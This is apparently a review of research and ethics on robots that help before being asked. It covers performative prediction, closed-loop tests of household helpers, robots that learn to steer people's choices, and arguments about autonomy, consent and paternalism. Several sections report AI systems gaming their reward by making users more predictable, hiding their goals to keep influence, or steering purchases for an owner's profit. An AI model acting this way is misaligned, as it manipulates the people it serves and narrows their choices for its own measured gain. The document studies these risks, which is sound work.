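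Engineers now retrain Maya's robot on its log. The log shows coffee on 70% of afternoons, so the robot raises its estimate from 50% to 70% and keeps making coffee. The next month's log shows 70% again, so further retraining changes nothing. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a model "performatively stable" because it has the smallest possible error on the data that its own use produces. It can still be wrong about what people would do without it.

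The robot can even settle on the wrong favourite. If Maya would choose coffee alone on a share b of afternoons, a robot that always makes coffee will record a share of

b + (1 − b) × s.

With s = 0.4, this is more than half whenever b is more than one sixth. So even if she would choose tea on four afternoons out of five, a robot that started with coffee would record coffee 52% of the time and conclude that coffee was her usual drink. A robot that started with tea would record tea 88% of the time, so either robot would seem to have chosen correctly.

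The outcome is different if the robot varies what it makes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses cases in which an outcome depends partly on something the model cannot affect and partly on the model's own prediction. One example is a video site that gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer, so that people do watch them for longer. In the simplest case,

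next prediction = α × stable signal + β × current prediction.

The stable signal is the part the model cannot affect, such as the quality of the video, and β is the strength of the feedback. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining settles at α / (1 − β) times the stable signal.

Suppose Maya's robot makes coffee on a share q of afternoons, where q is its current estimate of how often she wants it, and tea on the rest. The share of coffee in the next log is then

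next q = (1 − s) × b + s × q.

This has Hardt's form, with α = 1 − s and β = s, so the estimate settles at b, the true share. A robot that starts at 90% coffee moves to 66%, then 56%, then 53%, and approaches 50%. But varying the drink also makes the robot wrong more often. If Maya would choose coffee on 80% of afternoons, always making coffee would match her choice 80% of the time, while varying the drink in this way would match it only 68% of the time.

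Hardt also shows how to calculate β from successive rounds of retraining, using the fact that each change in the prediction is β times the previous one. In the example, the first two changes are 24 and 9.6 percentage points, so β is 9.6/24 = 0.4, the value of s. This method works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. It also cannot be used for the robot that always makes coffee, because that robot's prediction has stopped changing.

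Having that robot make nothing on randomly chosen afternoons is a direct check for the error, which cannot be detected from the log alone. Maya would have coffee on 50% of those afternoons, compared with 70% of the others. By the approximation used for the candy experiment, about 90 afternoons of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, if months of ready-made coffee have changed her taste, she will also choose coffee more often on afternoons when the robot makes nothing. Detecting that change would require a record of her choices from before the robot arrived, or a comparison with similar people who never had one.

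### Measuring help against the robot's absence

Patel and Chernova's definition of useful help includes a comparison with what would happen without the robot. They distinguish three levels of assistance by what the robot knows. In reactive assistance, it knows both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. In collaborative proactive assistance, it knows the goal, such as assembling a particular product, but has to predict the person's next step. In unprompted proactive assistance, it also has to infer the goal, as Maya's robot does.

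Let ξ be everything that happens with the robot present, and ξ′ everything that would have happened without it. V is the total value of the goals achieved, C_h is the cost of the person's actions and C_r is the cost of the robot's. The robot changes value and cost by

ΔV = V(ξ) − V(ξ′)

ΔC = [C_h(ξ) + C_r(ξ)] − [C_h(ξ′) + C_r(ξ′)]

and its net contribution is ΔV − ΔC.

If Maya wanted coffee, she gets the same drink for less work, so the robot has helped. If she wanted tea and pours the coffee away, the robot has added to her work. If she wanted tea but drinks the coffee, she saves some work but gets a drink she values less. The last case counts as a success in measured accuracy, but ΔV − ΔC subtracts the value she lost.

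Nobody can observe ξ′ on a real afternoon, but researchers can specify it in a simulation.

### Simulated people who react

Patel and Chernova tested robots in three simulated households over several weeks. The robots helped by moving objects, such as taking a bowl from the cupboard to the table. A dataset based on typical routines supplied the moves each simulated person would have made without a robot. If the robot had already made a move, the person skipped it. If the robot did something unexpected, a language model determined whether the person left the object there, put it back or took it to where they would need it next. They also tested a scripted person, who followed the original plan and fetched each object from wherever the robot had left it.

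The researchers compared their method, GAP, with two earlier ones, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, and with an "oracle" that knew every future move and acted one time step ahead. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a robot does much of what the person would have done and little else. It also gives the net share of the person's moves that each robot saved, after subtracting any extra moves needed to undo its mistakes. Disturbed moves are those the person still had to make, but from the wrong starting place.

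| Method | F1 on recordings | F1 with scripted person | F1 with reacting person | Net moves saved (reacting person) | Moves disturbed (reacting person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GAP | not given | 0.452 | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle | not given | 0.651 | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK did best on the recordings and worst with the reacting person. For every 100 moves the person would have made alone, it created about 160 extra moves, even though the researchers had limited it to two actions per time step.

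Such failures don't show up in a recording because the next scene shows the kitchen as the person left it, even if the robot would have misplaced a bowl. In closed-loop evaluation, the robot has to continue from its own mistake, in a situation it has not learned to handle. Patel and Chernova illustrate the danger with a simple model in which every mistake makes the next one more likely. A robot that starts with a 10% error rate and gets one percentage point worse with each mistake will be wrong every time after 90 mistakes. The model leaves out recovery, so it describes the worst case, and GAP did not break down in this way.

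SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 to 0.264, and most of that fall appeared with the scripted person, who does not adapt to the robot. A robot's own changes to a room can therefore make its predictions worse, even if nobody reacts to them. The person's reactions also made the robot much less helpful. SLaTe-PRO saved a net 16.6% of moves with the scripted person and only 2.1% with the reacting one. STREAK went from saving 20.3% to adding 159.9%, and a language model that Patel and Chernova simply asked to predict the person's next moves went from saving 19.5% to adding 174.5%.

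Another test examined the effect of retraining by having some robots only watch until the last five days, so their training data contained only the scripted person's own moves. GAP then saved a net 36.1% of moves, compared with 30.8% when it had acted throughout and learned from the results. SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% after watching and 16.6% after acting. STREAK did better after acting, saving 20.3% compared with almost nothing after watching, so training on data that includes a robot's own actions does not always make the robot perform worse.

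GAP's 17.7% is a benefit only if the disturbed moves are not too annoying. Patel and Chernova report the two figures separately because the trouble a disturbance causes varies with the person and the task. If the average disturbance takes more than about 1.5 times as much effort as an ordinary move (17.7 / 11.7), for example because the person has to search for the bowl, the robot makes more work than it saves.

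### Learning from what people undo

GAP groups past moves into goals such as making breakfast, infers which goal the person is pursuing now, and predicts which will come next. To learn from corrections, it estimates how often the person builds on the robot's placement of each object at each destination instead of reversing it. It then gives less weight to placements the person tends to reverse. After a rejection, it is less likely to repeat that placement the same day.

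The robot also learns how early to act. For each type of action, the limit starts at 30 minutes ahead, rises by about 1.7 minutes after a success, and falls by about 3.3 minutes after the person reverses or replaces what the robot did. The limit therefore holds steady when the person rejects about one action in three.

When Patel and Chernova left rejected actions out of the training data, net savings with the scripted person fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. Removing these actions might seem safer, because the robot would not learn to repeat them, but the researchers suspect that the remaining data no longer resembled the household in which the robot had to work.

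Learning from undone actions helps, but it catches only the mistakes that people bother to correct. Maya would have chosen tea on 50% of afternoons, but she rejects the coffee on only 30%. That is below the one-in-three rate at which GAP's limit holds steady, so the same rule would make her robot start the coffee slightly earlier. Undoing is most informative when it is easy, as with putting back a cup, and some actions, such as cooking a meal, can't be undone at all. Occasional days without help would reveal some of the mistakes that people tolerate.

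The simulation cannot show how many mistakes real people would tolerate. The researchers instructed the language model to minimise the person's effort, and to undo a placement only if leaving the object there would do harm, such as letting food spoil, or if the person had no foreseeable use for it. The model's acceptance of the robot's actions partly reflects these instructions. Patel and Chernova say studies with real users should check whether a language model is a good substitute for them.

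### What the simulated people cannot lose

The simulated people may pursue a planned goal sooner, but they never adopt a new one, so ΔV is close to zero and the results mostly measure effort. Patel and Chernova give an example of the kind of goal change this leaves out. A busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette. A robot that has learned only the original breakfast cannot help with the omelette.

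This is a welcome change of goal, and the researchers prove that a robot that allows for such changes does at least as well as one that assumes fixed goals. The proof assumes that people switch to goals of higher net value, so it does not cover someone who settles for coffee out of inertia.

The calculation has no separate term for lost skill or changed preferences, and these could even make a robot look better. Suppose that after a year, Maya has come to prefer coffee and has forgotten how to work the machine. The coffee now matches her preference, and making it herself would take more effort than before. Her dependence raises the robot's measured value if its help is compared with what would happen if it were absent today, but the lost skill can count against it if the comparison is with what her life would be like had the robot never come.

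Simulated users could have more ways to change. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes tests for software assistants in ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. The simulated user's trust depends on earlier interactions, and later events depend on what both the user and the assistant have done. Sometimes the assistant's best action is to do nothing, because the user has already solved the problem or no longer cares about it. A household simulation could add skills that fade without practice and preferences that shift with experience, but researchers would still have to study real people to learn how quickly either happens.

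### Robots that learn to lead people

The robots in these simulations influence people as a side effect. Other researchers design robots to use their influence, often without programming a specific way to persuade people. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes a robot that has to pick up the same block as a person. It earns the most reward when both go for the block closest to the robot. Maximising its reward over many rounds can therefore lead the robot to guide the person towards that block.

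Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, tested a similar idea with 18 people. In each round, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. Only the robot knew which tower it was meant to get. It received 0 points if every block was in the right place and −800 if none was. Its objective was to maximise

Σᵢ γⁱ × (expected reward in round i),

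where γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later rounds less weight. Because the sum covers future rounds, the robot can gain from changing what the person will do next. It used its experience of the last few rounds to predict how the person would respond to a given layout.

Within the 35 towers that each person built, the robot learned to spread out the blocks so that people built its target tower or one close to it. A robot using an earlier method often left all the blocks at similar distances, and people then built more or less random towers. The difference over the last five rounds was significant (p < 0.001), but the reported test has 88 degrees of freedom. This suggests that the test treated 90 towers from only 18 people as independent observations, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

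The experiment shows that a robot can lead people to a result they don't know about, but not that it can overcome what they want. Participants had no reason to prefer one tower to another, and the researchers told them which stacking rule to follow, such as building from the top down. The robot mainly had to discover the rule and arrange the blocks to suit it. By contrast, someone choosing a drink has preferences and can ignore the layout.

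A robot's influence can fade as people get to know it, but designers can slow this down. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), robots kept their influence longer when they behaved less predictably and hid their goals.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* treats how a person responds as a hidden state that the robot's actions change. The robot maximises its total reward while updating its estimate of that state. In studies with a drone (11 people) and a simulated car (20 people), robots based on this approach maintained their influence across more than 25 interactions better than earlier robots did. Familiarity with a robot therefore does not reliably protect people from its influence if the robot is designed to adapt to that familiarity. The studies did not test whether familiarity protects people from accidental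 influence.

### Changing what a person wants or understands

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) model how a robot's actions change a person's goals, preferences or understanding of the robot. The model predicts the next value of one of these from its starting value and everything the person has done and seen so far. The robot can then account for this change when planning its actions.

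In one simulation, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has enough room. The arm's movement is an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's. If x is the arm's position, θ* the tray with room, u the blended command and u_H the person's command, the robot maximises

−(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖².

The first term penalises distance from the right tray, the second penalises effort and the third penalises departing from the person's command. Q and R are weights. No term rewards the robot for changing the person's mind, but the third penalty shrinks if the person starts steering towards the robot's tray, so persuading them early reduces how much the robot has to intervene later.

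In the simulation, a robot that made the more realistic assumption that people can change their goals was less likely to give way to the person than one that assumed people never do. The first robot pushed harder at the start, and the simulated person adopted its goal. The second worked against the person for a while, then gave up and carried out the person's commands.

The simulation partly builds in this result, because its simulated people treat the arm's movements as evidence about which goal or way of moving is best, even when the robot caused those movements. The researchers also assume that the robot knows the right answer. That is reasonable when two of three trays are full, but not when the choice is between coffee and tea, because no sensor can establish which is better.

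The experiment with real people concerned their skill rather than their goals. Ten people steered a robot arm that drifted to one side, sometimes with a robot that taught them by exaggerating the drift at first. Its objective was to make the person's understanding of the arm as accurate as possible while intervening as little as possible. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with the teaching robot, but they did not report significantly better performance or understanding, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. The objective also shows how designers could include a person's skill in the reward, so that the robot is rewarded for making itself less necessary.

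### Prompting people to reveal their goals

A robot can also influence people in order to find out what they want. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot helped prepare one of 30 meals without knowing which. Suppose the ingredients so far suit both a salad and a stew. If the robot puts something in the pan, it has guessed stew. If it instead fetches another ingredient that both meals need, the person has to make the next move that distinguishes them, such as adding kale to the bowl for salad or to the pan for stew.

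The robot finds such moments by comparing what people with different goals would do next. The more their likely actions differ, the more the person's next move will reveal. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total of

λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost,

where the experiments set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10. The first term should favour actions that suit many meals. (As printed, the detailed formula would penalise such actions, so the sign is probably wrong.)

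In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps when neither partner made a mistake. This method added 0.70 steps, while three alternatives added between 7.02 and 11.0. The researchers also tried it on a real robot, with one of them as the partner. It took one extra step for one recipe and three for the other.

This kind of influence changes which steps the person does and when, but is meant to leave them the choice of meal. For example, a household robot could get out a cup and boil water, which suit both coffee and tea, and let the person pick up the coffee or the tea. The same technique can work against a person. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot startled the hider into moving, then kept out of sight to see where they were heading, and caught them sooner.

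The method assumes that the person's goal stays fixed, so its tests could not detect a robot that changes the goal while trying to discover it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, drop that assumption. Their robot tracks combinations of past actions and infers that a person has switched meals when none of the combinations fits a single recipe. It then works out which of those actions are still useful. In the simulations, people switched at random, not because of the robot. If the robot's action had caused a switch, the robot would help with the new meal in the same way, and the method would not reveal why the person had switched.

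### Why predictable people make a robot look better

Suppose a correct guess saves Maya 60 seconds and a wrong one wastes 30. The average time saved is then

60 × p − 30 × (1 − p).

If she would choose coffee on half of afternoons, a robot that always makes coffee saves her an average of 15 seconds a day. If she came to want coffee on 90% of afternoons, it would save her 51 seconds. The robot would more than triple the time it saves without learning anything new about her, so a robot rewarded for efficiency could gain by narrowing her habits.

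Whether a robot would learn to change what it predicts depends on how its developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a small prediction task. A program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but makes the first number perfectly predictable in the next.

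Ordinary learning algorithms, which tried to reduce the error of the current round, did not exploit the chance to make their own task easier. Some did when the researchers added a second layer of training, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing programs with copies of the best. Programs that had made their own task easier performed better, so this layer favoured them. In a simulated news service, the second layer also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows that training can exploit drift but doesn't measure how easily real readers change.

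The evidence supports three narrower claims. Some training methods favour programs that make their own predictions easier. Simulated people change their goals when a robot can save effort by persuading them. Real people with no preference will build the tower that fits a robot's goal. None of the studies tested whether a household robot would learn to make its owner's life more routine; that claim is an inference from their results.

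The risk should be greater for a robot that maximises reward over many days, because a habit it encourages early on can increase its later reward. The risk is lower for GAP's planner because it scores each action by its timing, its fit with the current task and the person's past acceptance. But if a company tried several versions in people's homes and kept the one that saved the most moves, that choice could work like the second layer of training and might unintentionally favour a version that narrows people's habits.

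Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving programs between copies of the task, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from changing its surroundings. This worked in the small tasks but not well in the news simulation. The method would also be awkward for a household robot, which has to stay with one person to learn their routine. The researchers also point out that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them. Maya drinks less tea, for example, even though her coffee robot does not plan to change her habits.

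Researchers could test the inference by giving some households a robot rewarded for each day's savings and others a robot rewarded for savings over several months. They could withhold help on randomly chosen days and record how much people's meals, drinks and routines varied. If variety fell more with the second robot, that would be evidence that the long-term reward had made people more predictable.

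## Ethical arguments about help that comes before a request

Maya's robot has coffee ready at four, and on some afternoons she drinks it even though she would otherwise have made tea. Experiments and simulations can show how often this happens, but whether it matters depends on what personal autonomy requires, which philosophers disagree about.

### What makes a choice a person's own

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) divides theories of personal autonomy into procedural and substantive ones. Procedural theories consider only how people arrive at a choice. Harry Frankfurt holds that people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have, while John Christman holds that they must act on values they would not revise if they learned what had influenced them. Substantive theories also require people to act on the right values, such as the equal dignity of all people.

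Procedural theories have trouble with people who endorse something that harms them. The standard example is a 1950s housewife who was raised to believe that wives should obey their husbands, and who still approves of this on reflection. A related problem is adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to poor or unjust circumstances. Defenders of substantive theories can reject the housewife's values as false, but they then have to justify which values are right.

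Theories of autonomy disagree, but most require people to have certain skills, such as reflecting on their values, and to act on wants that are their own. People also need adequate options. Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear. He makes choices all day but has little autonomy. Early help could affect a person's options, thinking or wants, and there is a separate argument for each.

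### The prepared option is easier

1. A robot that prepares one option early makes that option easier to take than the others.
2. People sometimes take the easier option when they would have chosen another if both had been equally easy.
3. People have less control over a choice if it depends on a difference in effort that they did not arrange.
4. Therefore, preparing an option early can reduce people's control over their choices.

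Premise 2 is an empirical claim. The experiment with the slowed mouse cursor gives it some support, but the effect was small, and the candy experiment was inconclusive about whether a robot arm has a similar effect.

Premise 3 is easier to dispute. One option is nearly always easier than the rest, for example because the coffee is at the front of the cupboard. A robot that makes coffee also leaves tea as easy to make as before, so Maya seems to have gained something without losing anything.

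But Maya may have lost something, because the drink is now harder to refuse. To have tea, she has to leave a hot drink or pour it away, which may feel wasteful or rude. One participant in the candy experiment kept to a choice partly to save the robot work. Early help can therefore make one option easier and the alternatives less attractive.

Another reply is that people anticipate each other's wants all the time. A good waiter refills a water glass, a nurse brings a second pillow and a spouse puts the kettle on, and few would say that this reduces anyone's autonomy. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) use attentive service as a model in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*. They worked with disabled people to imagine an ideal feeding robot for restaurants and concluded that it should be unobtrusive, respond to the social situation and put the user first.

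The comparison with human helpers shows that anticipating a want is not wrong in itself, but robots may be worse at it. A waiter can stop pouring when a diner frowns, and a spouse who guesses wrong will soon find out. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) add in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people expect influence to be mutual, while a social robot can influence someone without being open to influence in the same way. A helper can also guess correctly and still not serve the person well, as when a waiter refills a glass with expensive wine unasked for a diner who did want more.

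### The robot does the thinking

1. Personal autonomy requires people to make the decisions that matter to them and to keep the skills they need for this.
2. When a robot acts on a prediction, people often stop thinking about the decision it has anticipated.
3. People who rarely practise making decisions become worse at it or less confident.
4. Therefore, anticipatory assistance can reduce personal autonomy even if every prediction is correct.

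Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Some people were relieved that a talking refrigerator robot chose their snacks, which supports premise 2, but no experiment with a household robot has tested premise 3 over months or years.

In their 2026 analysis of personalised robots, Andriella and colleagues see a serious danger of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they no longer expect their efforts to matter. They distinguish short-term from long-term shifts in autonomy. A robot that uses emotional cues or social pressure can reduce someone's autonomy within one session, but this is usually reversible. Over months of care or teaching, people may get used to leaving decisions to the robot and lose confidence in themselves.

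This is more a plausible forecast than a finding. Part of the support comes from research on AI in education. The care-home resident who would not sleep without Paro shows attachment, not a lost ability to decide. The analysis is more convincing about why developers might miss the problem. Saving people effort improves the efficiency and engagement scores that developers use to judge a robot, so they would have to measure users' skill and confidence separately to notice the problem.

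Formosa replies to the worry about lost decisions by arguing that delegating small choices can free people for larger ones. In one example, a businessman named Sam has a robot that picks out his shirt and tie and orders a taxi without being asked. Sam uses the time he saves to read documents for his meeting. He gives up choices he considers unimportant and gains time for something he values more. Robot autonomy and personal autonomy can therefore increase together.

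The example depends on its assumptions about Sam. Another man might care a lot about his clothes, or spend the extra minutes scrolling through his phone. To help both men, a robot would have to predict both what each would choose and how much he wants to make the choice himself.

Formosa also sets limits. An owner loses some autonomy if a robot decides whether to put through a phone call, whom they should date or which school their child should attend, even if they agreed to the arrangement and the robot decides well. How often the robot decides also matters. Sam loses nothing by letting a robot choose one shirt, but if it also decides his lunch, his diary and his evenings, he may get little practice at making decisions.

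A robot could instead help people think. Formosa suggests that it could set out the pros and cons of an important choice or point out a likely bias. He calls this a nudge to the "Reflective System", in contrast to nudges that work without conscious thought. Maya's robot could mention that she has had coffee all week and ask what she would like today. She would still take part in the decision, but the robot would save her less effort.

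### The robot changes what people want

1. A robot learns what a person wants from what the person does.
2. Over time, the robot's actions change what the person wants.
3. A want is fully a person's own only if they would accept the way they acquired it.
4. People would not always accept acquiring a want in this way.
5. Therefore, a robot may end up serving wants that are not fully the person's own.

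Premise 2 is the main empirical claim, though premise 4 also depends on what people would actually accept. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) defends premise 2 by arguing that robots are unusually good at influencing behaviour and that changes in behaviour can lead to changes in preferences. However, the experiments on robots and choice measured what people did, usually within a single session, and did not track their preferences for long enough to show a lasting change.

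A natural reply is that every preference has a cause. Maya may like tea because her parents drank it, and couples often pick up each other's tastes. If she comes to enjoy coffee just as much, it is hard to say what she has lost.

The idea of adaptive preferences helps to identify more serious cases than Maya's. Suppose a man stops wanting to cook because his robot never leaves him anything to do in the kitchen. He may say he is content, but that is weak evidence that he has lost nothing, because he may have adjusted to having less to do. Maya's new taste is not an obvious example of an adaptive preference, because having coffee ready is not a poor or unjust circumstance.

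### When help makes a choice possible

Help gives some disabled people an option they would not otherwise have. Formosa describes Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot can make the tea for her, finding its own way across the room without stepping on the cat. If she had to steer the robot by remote control, she would have more control over it but could not read.

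Sally's example is a strong case for help, but she asks for her tea, so it does not show that the robot should start before she asks. Helping before a request has an added benefit when asking is difficult, for instance for someone who speaks slowly or who would have to give an instruction before every mouthful of a meal.

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) propose that designers of assistive technology ask whether disabled people get to decide, not only whether they can do a task. Suppose a care home's robot brought Sally tea at three every day because that suited the staff. She could drink tea, but someone else would have decided when. *Relational autonomy with robots*, a 2026 study of meal-assistance robots in a palliative care hospital, suggests that the people around a patient matter as well, and treats the robot as part of the patient's whole network of care.

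The people who benefit most from help may also receive the most unwanted help. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, point out that people often help disabled people or dismiss their decisions simply because they are disabled. A robot could repeat this mistake. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot's model of a user may underestimate what the person can do, leading the robot to complete tasks the person could have managed.

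Ghosh and colleagues define robot-mediated paternalism as a robot's involvement in actions meant to benefit a user who does not know the aim or does not want it. They call it "mediated" because robots have no benevolent intentions of their own, so any judgement of a robot's behaviour must include its designers.

Their example is María, who lives alone after a stroke and has trouble with her memory, vision and balance. She refuses a nurse's visits and does not want to move into assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her and send him alerts. If he imposes it on her, its presence is paternalistic. If she accepts the robot but not the alerts, each alert is paternalistic. The definition covers both the aim and the method, so someone might want to eat better and still object to a robot that reports what they eat.

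By this definition, Maya's robot is not paternalistic if she knows it is meant to save her trouble and wants it to. It would be paternalistic if it secretly made decaffeinated coffee because it had inferred that she was sleeping badly. Paternalism therefore covers only some of the ways early help can affect a choice. Ghosh and colleagues accept that overriding someone's decision can be part of good care, for example when a person with dementia is in danger. They offer no general rule for such cases, but plan a checklist to make designers state their reasons.

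### Whether people can consent in advance

One apparent solution is to get people's agreement before the robot starts anticipating their needs. Formosa distinguishes three designs. With "opt in", a robot acts only if the person chooses it. With "opt out", it acts unless the person stops it. For example, a robot might call an ambulance after a fall unless the person cancels within ten seconds. With "no way out", the person cannot intervene. A household robot could combine the first two. Maya might opt in once, and the robot would then make coffee every day unless she stopped it.

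Berzuk and colleagues doubt that agreeing to use a social robot is always informed consent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to decide freely.
2. Social robots prompt people to respond as if to a living being, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.
3. These responses can distort people's understanding or put pressure on their decisions.
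4. Therefore, giving people accurate information is not enough to secure informed consent.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, participants knew they could stop a dull task at any time, yet almost half obeyed a robot that urged them to continue. They also cite the evacuation experiment as one where a robot led people to take a wrong turn. This is weaker support, because the robot in the main trial pointed to a real exit.

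The argument applies most clearly to robots with faces, voices or apparent feelings. An industrial arm that reaches for a banana creates less of an illusion, though some participants in the candy experiment still wanted to save such an arm some effort. The argument would go too far if it required consent to be free of all social influence, because people could then never consent to friendship. Berzuk and colleagues accept that some influence is unavoidable and often harmless. They recommend that designers reduce the mismatch between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and protect people's freedom to decide whether to interact with it.

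Another problem applies even to robots without social features. Andriella and colleagues point out that people may agree to a camera or microphone without knowing what a robot will infer from the recordings. Maya might accept a camera in her kitchen so that the robot can time her coffee, but not expect it to infer that she is depressed. Letting users program the robot, as in the survey by Yang and colleagues, would reduce this problem if the robot followed only the rules its users had taught it.

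### Would the person endorse the influence?

Since people cannot foresee everything a robot will do, one could judge its influence afterwards. Christman's theory suggests that an influence is acceptable if the person would endorse it once they knew about it. This test allows the influence of the waiter and of Sam's robot, and it does not require anyone to decide whether coffee is better than tea. It would rule out an influence that works only while the person is unaware of it and that they would object to if they knew.

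In principle, the test also covers unintended influence, because it depends on the person's reaction, not the designer's purpose. But someone has to discover the influence before they can tell the person about it, and the log kept by Maya's robot does not show it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems will influence their users' preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, and that leaving this influence out of a system's model does not solve the problem. It compares the omission to trying to make a system fair by hiding sensitive traits from it. A company could not honestly pass the endorsement test by choosing not to look for its system's influence.

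Maya's answer may also depend on how someone describes the influence. She might accept each cup of coffee as a small convenience but object to a year in which she almost stopped drinking tea. The test therefore has to cover the overall pattern as well as each occasion.

A deeper problem arises when influence has already changed the person judging it. Suppose that after a year Maya prefers coffee, learns how this happened and says she does not mind. Her approval may be a product of the influence she is judging. Asking what she would have said a year earlier avoids this, but it puts too much weight on her old tastes, since people often learn to like things they expected to hate and are glad they did.

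It would be better to ask the earlier Maya about the process. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, so a good result does not always excuse the way it came about. Before the robot arrives, Maya could say whether she minds it gradually changing her tastes and whether she wants to know when it does. She could then answer again every few months. If she approves each time and can still easily choose tea, her approval is more convincing than a single answer at the end.

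This is still not conclusive, because a robot could also change how much she minds being influenced. Substantive theories of autonomy offer an independent check because they require her to keep certain abilities and a sense of her own worth, whatever she says. Researchers could test some of this, for example by checking whether she can still plan an afternoon without the robot and feels able to refuse its help.

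*SHAPE* (2023) instead treats influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrongful. This avoids relying on the judgment of a person whom the influence may have changed. Blackmail, for example, is wrong even if the victim later becomes grateful for the result. But a robot that makes coffee too often may not deceive or threaten anyone, so a list of wrongful properties could miss harm that builds up by accident. The endorsement test is more useful for identifying possible harm of this kind, though it cannot always establish whether the help is harmful.

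### Side effects, steering and who gains

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* calls a robot's way of acting influential if it earns the robot more expected reward than its original way of acting and changes how the person behaves. The definition does not mention intention. Suppose Maya's robot earns a point for every prepared drink she accepts. If the robot changes what she drinks, it meets both conditions compared with a robot that waits for orders, even though nobody designed it to change her choices.

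Deliberate steering by a robot's owner can look exactly like a mistake by the robot. Suppose a smoothie shop makes more money on artificial banana flavouring than on real bananas. One robot reaches for the flavouring because it misread the customer's gaze, and another because its owner has rewarded it for selling the flavouring, but the customer sees the same movement. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to look at the robot's objective or check whether its mistakes favour the more profitable item.

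Who gains from the help then matters a great deal. Andriella and colleagues hold that a robot may influence people if this helps them achieve what they want, if it does so openly, and if they know enough to refuse. The robot that misread the customer's gaze was at least meant to serve the customer. The robot with the sales target fails on both purpose and openness if the shop hides the target. Formosa argues that a robot that manipulates people for a company's benefit treats them merely as means to an end. Customers may notice when a robot pushes too hard, as students did with the most forward shoe-shop assistant, but it is harder to recognise a sales pitch when a robot arm just starts moving.

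A side effect can also become steering. If the shop learns that early movements sell more flavouring and keeps the setting for that reason, it has chosen the effect. Even before that, a lack of intention would not remove all responsibility. Berzuk and colleagues compare this to bars, which profit from selling alcohol and therefore have a legal duty to take steps to keep their customers safe, even if they don't want anyone to get hurt.

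At home, Maya may gain time at first, and the company may gain a sale. But Formosa warns that dependence on the robot would make her autonomy vulnerable to the decisions of a profit-seeking firm. A software update might make the robot less useful to her, or the company might start charging for something she can no longer easily do herself.

An employer's robot raises a different problem, because a worker may be unable to switch it off. A factory robot that fetches each tool early saves the worker from waiting and lets the employer produce more, but it may also remove the pauses when the worker used to rest. Researchers who compared only the worker's choices with and without the robot could miss this loss, because the worker might take the same steps in the same order, only faster.
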